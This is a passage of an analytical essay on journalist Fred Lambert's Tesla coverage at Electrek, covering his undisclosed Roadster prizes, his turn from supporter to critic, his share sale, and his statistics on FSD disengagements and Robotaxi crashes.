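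By contrast, he left his stake out of Electrek's *Tesla makes it hard to get $50,000 Roadster deposit refunded* (2025). The article is about Marques Brownlee, a YouTuber who had earned one free Roadster and a second at half price, and who had trouble canceling the one he had paid a deposit on. Lambert explained how the referral prizes worked but did not tell readers that he had won two of the cars himself. That omission is hard to defend, because the story would not have made sense without the prizes.

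On September 15, 2026, he opened an opinion piece, *Tesla’s new Roadster teaser hints at a ‘Cyber’ redesign it doesn’t need* (Lambert, 2026), by arguing that the car had never needed a redesign: "It needed to ship." He had made much the same argument in 2023. He didn't mention at the start that he was owed two of the cars, but in 2023 he had also left that until the Take.

Five days later, Lambert reported in *Tesla reopens $50,000 Roadster reservations ahead of October 1 unveil* (2026) that Tesla was asking for $5,000 by credit card and another $45,000 by wire transfer within 10 days, before it had shown buyers the production car. He described Tesla's missed deadlines and the refund problems that Brownlee and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had faced, but did not mention his own wait there. If he disclosed it at all, he did so later in the article.

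Lambert's story warned readers to think twice about paying a deposit for the Roadster, even though new deposits would give Tesla more money and more reason to build it. So it doesn't read like an attempt to protect his prize. But someone deciding whether to pay $50,000 would still want to know that he had been waiting since 2019 for two Roadsters.

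## From supporter of Tesla to critic of its self-driving claims

In June 2018 a critic accused Lambert of making excuses for Tesla drivers who took their hands off the wheel. Lambert started criticizing the company in 2019, five years before he sold his shares. By February 2026 he was reporting that Tesla's Robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers, though he still praises some of the company's software.

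### Autopilot warnings

Alex Roy made the 2018 criticism in The Drive. Tesla had changed Autopilot to remind drivers more often to hold the wheel, and Lambert's headline called the reminder a "nag". In his Take, Lambert saw some merit in owners' objections to holding the wheel, because he thought watching the road mattered more, as long as the driver could grab the wheel quickly.

Roy replied that half a second can decide whether a driver avoids a crash, and that people who rely on automation become inattentive and lose skill. He also accused Lambert of writing about the add-on driving kit sold by the company Comma.ai without mentioning that it used a camera to check the driver's eyes, though Lambert had mentioned its music and navigation apps. Tesla, by contrast, checked for hands with a sensor that registers force on the steering wheel, which can't tell whether the driver is looking at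 the road.

Roy was right that the camera was worth mentioning. But his quotations show that Lambert ended by calling Tesla's rule "a good thing for safety", so Lambert sympathized with the drivers without telling them to let go. Roy also attacked a story about the first "full self-driving features", which Musk had promised for that August. Lambert had warned in that story that the features didn't mean the car would "actually drive itself".

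### Musk's complaint in 2019

In April 2019 Musk asked Lambert on Twitter how he had been "shamed into being de facto anti-Tesla by social media trolls". Musk added that Electrek's tone had changed over several months and that "everyone noticed".

Lambert agreed that he had become more critical but gave a different reason. He told Inverse that Tesla had made some "weird moves", such as switching to online-only sales and suddenly laying off staff, and that he knew people whose pay it had cut. In a 2020 opinion piece for Electrek, he pointed out that Musk had since reversed some of those decisions. Lambert's explanation is more believable than Musk's because he criticized specific decisions, and Musk himself reconsidered some of them.

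The quarrel was not about self-driving. Musk had predicted that a million Teslas could be ready to work as robotaxis in 2020. Lambert said he would be "pleasantly shocked" if that happened, but thought it might take only "two or three years" longer, which meant 2022 or 2023. His estimate was too optimistic by at least two years. Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in June 2025 with employees in the cars to monitor them, and first carried passengers without an employee on board in January 2026.

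In the 2020 piece he still described himself as a "satisfied shareholder" and called Musk "a hero of mine". He estimated that he had written about 6,000 articles on Tesla in five years, about 95% of them positive. Business Insider (2020) reported on the piece because it came from a well-known supporter of Musk.

Lambert mainly argued that some Tesla fans attacked anyone who criticized the company, including him, and that a few had asked his publisher to fire him. Musk listened to these fans on Twitter, so he was getting bad information. Lambert called this a corrupted "feedback loop", a phrase he used again four years later when explaining why he had sold his shares.

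### Why he sold his shares

The September 2024 post in Electrek gives four main reasons for the sale. The first is that Tesla had changed its mission. Lambert had invested because he wanted electric cars and renewable energy to replace fossil fuels, and he thought the company was now focused mostly on AI, self-driving and robots. Its deliveries were falling for the first time in a decade, and Musk had canceled electric car programs in favor of the Robotaxi.

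His second reason was that he no longer trusted Musk. He thought social media and a cult of personality had broken Musk's feedback loop. Lambert also thought Musk had disqualified himself from running a public company by threatening to build AI products elsewhere unless he got 25% control of Tesla. Many senior people had left Tesla, which Lambert attributed partly to Musk.

The third reason was the shareholders' vote on Musk's pay. A judge had struck down a package worth about $50 billion after evidence emerged of flaws in how the board had won the original approval. Shareholders then backed the same package again, with 73% in favor. Lambert wrote that Musk had canceled Tesla employees' stock options about a month before the judge's decision. Lambert decided that he no longer had much in common with the other investors.

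Finally, he feared a recession and wanted more cash. Tesla's stock had risen 10% in two days, so it seemed like a good time to sell. This reason had nothing to do with how Tesla was run, and he could have left it out if he had only wanted to look principled.

Jalopnik's *Elon Musk's Antics Cause Tesla Superfan Journalist To Sell His Shares* called Lambert's reasons for selling "perfectly sound" but said they had been just as sound a year or two earlier. It argued that anyone still supporting Musk in 2023 had already waited too long to stop. Lambert had partly conceded this, writing that the problems had been clear to him for a few years but that he "naively" expected things to go back to normal.

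### The arithmetic of self-driving

Lambert added a "side note" to the post for investors who were keeping their shares in case Tesla solved self-driving. Tesla didn't publish figures on disengagements, which are moments when the driver takes over from the software, so Lambert used a website where owners report their drives. For the latest version of FSD, it showed 128 miles between critical disengagements, the ones drivers make for safety.

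He wrote that "most experts" thought a robotaxi service without supervision needed to be 400 to 1,000 times better, though he named none of them. The multiplication gives the distance a car would have to cover:

- 128 × 400 = 51,200 miles
- 128 × 1,000 = 128,000 miles

By comparison, a sixfold improvement, which Lambert said Musk was suggesting might come within months, would have given only 768 miles.

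The target's weakness is that it depends on the starting point. The same multipliers applied to an earlier version's 189 miles would give 75,600 to 189,000 miles. How safe a driverless car needs to be shouldn't depend on how well the last update performed. A fixed target would be better, and Roth proposed one in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. Roth estimated that Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, was covering about 30,000 city miles between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers. That is equivalent to about 48,000 miles on the tracker's mix of roads, which is close to Lambert's lower figure.

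The tracker has limits too. Its users are volunteers who tend to be experienced with FSD and decide for themselves when to take over. Its results also depend on the mix of roads. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the tracker's figure for city driving was 40 miles per critical intervention, up from 21. When a version is new, a single critical disengagement can halve its score. An early release of version 14 reached 9,300 city miles on a handful of drives, but the figure fell sharply when more people used the software. Roth found no evidence that the software had become much worse.

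| FSD version | Miles between critical disengagements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3.6 | 189 | Electrek |
| 12.5.1 | 128 | Electrek |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | Roth |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | Roth |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | about 1,950 | Roth |

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) gave a lower figure of about 340 miles for version 13.2.9, which shows how much a score can change as drivers add data.

The June 2026 figure is about 15 times the one Lambert used, a gain made in less than two years. It would still have to increase 26- to 66-fold to reach his range. Roth expects FSD to match Waymo's threshold around 2031, but that projection rests on six data points and has a very wide margin of error.

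Lambert was right that Musk's timetable was unrealistic, but Tesla started carrying passengers without a monitor long before the tracker showed anything close to 51,200 miles. Tesla could do this because the Robotaxis use a modified version of FSD in limited areas, with remote staff who can take over. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for judging when customers' cars might drive themselves than for predicting when a small taxi service could begin.

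### Musk's private messages

In August 2025 Lambert used private messages from Musk as evidence against him in the Electrek article *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving*. The dispute was about sensors. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Musk had just written publicly that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", meaning that when the sensors disagree, the car has no way to determine which is right. He said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

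Lambert compared this with messages Musk had sent him in May 2021, when Tesla began removing radar. Musk wrote that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar, because vision had become so good that radar mostly added noise. He added that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but claimed that no such radar existed. Lambert sent him examples of such radars and got no reply.

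The two statements conflict only in part. Musk gave the same view of the radar Tesla was using in private in 2021 as he did in public in 2025. But his broader 2025 claim that radar reduces safety conflicts with his 2021 message, in which he accepted that a better radar would help. Waymo now uses high-resolution radar, so the 2021 message is relevant and Lambert had good reason to publish it.

It doesn't prove that Musk was lying. He may have changed his mind in four years, or he may still have believed that no radar was good enough. Lambert wrote in the Take that Musk was "partly correct", because badly combined sensor data adds noise. As in the Saleen dispute, Lambert quoted his evidence accurately but made an accusation that went beyond it.

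### The review of FSD version 14

Lambert was more balanced in Electrek's *I tested Tesla’s latest ‘mind blowing’ Full Self-Driving v14*, published in December 2025. He had driven about 125 miles in a new Model 3, which he got because his old one couldn't run the update. He called the software the most impressive driver-supervised system in a consumer vehicle. He felt it drove more confidently and more like a human than version 12, which he had used for about 80% of his driving. It could also drive from one parking space to another, which removed many disengagements.

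He had to intervene often, but never for safety. Twice he took over because the car hadn't moved into the right lane in time for an exit. After passing another car, it also repeatedly started to return to the right lane, then drifted back for no obvious reason. An earlier Electrek article had reported more serious complaints from other drivers, including that their cars stopped at the side of the road seemingly at random.

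A driver can learn a lot about comfort from a 125-mile test, but very little about safety. The tracker's figure for a slightly later release is one critical disengagement every 1,051 miles. At that rate, most drivers would have none in 125 miles.

Lambert judged FSD by what Tesla had sold. Since 2016 the company had told buyers that their cars had the hardware for full autonomy, and he had paid for FSD on a car whose computer he now thought would never deliver it. "As long as it is not that, it is a failure," he wrote. The complaint is fair from a customer, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether the current software is worth using. He was less fair to people who liked the software, whom he mostly divided into those who ignored Tesla's promises and "bad drivers".

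He also conceded that FSD might work without supervision in a small area with remote monitoring. Tesla began doing this in Austin the following month.

### Fourteen Robotaxi crashes

In February 2026, Lambert counted 14 crashes since the service launched (*Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, Electrek, 2026). He used reports that Tesla must file with NHTSA, and Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the same total. Lambert also noticed that Tesla had revised its report on a July 2025 crash, from property damage only to an injury that needed hospital treatment.

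Lambert estimated the crash rate himself. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, and he assumed the fleet had reached about 800,000 by mid-January. Dividing that by 14 crashes gives one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's safety report, the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, about a quarter as often. Fortune (2026) repeated the estimate. Lambert also used a human benchmark of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which made the Robotaxis look about eight times worse than human drivers.

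The eightfold figure is the weaker of the two, because Tesla must report bumps that nobody would call the police about. In one of the 14 crashes, a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put the human average at about one crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported ones, which would make the Robotaxis' crash rate 3.5 times the human rate. Even that average may leave out many 1 mph bumps.

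Both comparisons have other problems. The human averages include highway driving, whereas the Robotaxis mostly used city streets, where collisions are more likely. Paid miles may also leave out trips between passengers, which would make the crash rate look too high. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two to seven times the human rate, assuming the crashes were independent of one another.

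Tesla's supporters objected that other drivers had caused some of the crashes. Four of the 14 crashes happened while the Tesla was stationary. Lambert accepted this but replied that Tesla's figure for human drivers also includes crashes those drivers didn't cause. He was right. Another good argument for his view was that nearly all the miles were driven with a monitor on board, who had probably prevented some crashes. The evidence justified doubting Tesla's claim that its system was safer than human drivers, but it was too limited to support Lambert's conclusion that the crash rate showed "a fundamental performance gap".

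By June, Tesla had reported 18 crashes and released descriptions it had previously kept secret. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*, Lambert reported that most of the crashes weren't the system's fault. "We've always said that it was most likely the case," he wrote, although in February he had accepted this for only "some" of them. He also warned against concluding much from the latest clean report, because only 14 cars were running without a monitor. This caution was sensible, but he had been less careful about small numbers when the news was bad.

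EVwire (2026) viewed Tesla's clean report more favorably than Lambert did and listed 143 Robotaxis in Austin, compared with his 16. The two were probably counting different things, since Lambert included only cars that volunteers had seen in the past week.

In July, Tesla's AI chief told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Whether that is accurate depends on which incidents count as notable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

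Those 24 crashes happened over nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. By Lambert's method, that is about 2.8 times the human rate, which is better than his February estimate even though no monitor was on board to help. Motorhead presents the autumn figures as a deterioration, but if Tesla's July mileage was right, the fleet drove most of its miles after that, so more crashes don't necessarily mean worse driving.

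By November, Tesla had reported 43 Robotaxi crashes. Electrek's count included eight involving the Cybercab, four of them with a human supervising (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

Lambert made a clearer statistical mistake in October, in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). He identified five crashes in which a remote employee was driving, two of them at about 1 mph or less, and stressed that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision. But a takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report, so the reports can't show how often takeovers fail. Motorhead made a more useful comparison with Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, whose more than 2,700 reports described no crash with a remote operator driving.

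### Why the coverage changed

Lambert's sale of his shares can't explain the whole change, because he criticized Tesla in 2019 and Musk's judgment in 2020 while he still owned stock. The sale may have freed him to use harsher language, since the article accusing Musk of lying came afterward. But he still had a claim to two free Roadsters, so he never became financially independent of Tesla.

New facts explain more of Lambert's change of view. In 2018 nobody could count Robotaxi crashes or know that Tesla would miss its self-driving deadlines for years. He also learned as a customer that his old car was unlikely to get what he had paid for. Jalopnik's objection has some force, because many of Lambert's complaints about Musk were already old by 2024. He seems to have needed time to stop giving Musk the benefit of the doubt, and his worry about the feedback loop in 2020 suggests that this began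 long before he sold.

His audience may have changed as well. The most popular comments under the 2024 sale post, the article on Musk's messages and the FSD review all criticize Tesla or its software. Under the network's old pay arrangement, when many readers were Tesla fans, Lambert had a reason to write favorable stories. An audience that enjoys criticism would instead encourage hostile ones. But commenters are a small and unusual group of readers, and they may have come because his coverage had already changed.

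Musk accused Lambert of bias against Tesla as early as 2019. More recently, Lambert has said that Tesla supporters accuse him of blaming the company for other drivers' mistakes and ignoring how few crashes it has reported compared with Waymo. The Waymo comparison is weak because Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles when Lambert responded, while Tesla had only a few dozen active ones. The objection about blame is stronger as a complaint about emphasis, because the February article gave the crash rate in its headline but left the question of fault to its commentary section, Electrek's Take.

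The best evidence for the supporters' case is in Lambert's own articles, which used the word "lying", drew a firm conclusion from 14 crashes and made a misleading point about remote takeovers. But he also praised version 14, published Musk's qualification about radar and told readers when most of the crashes turned out not to be Tesla's fault.
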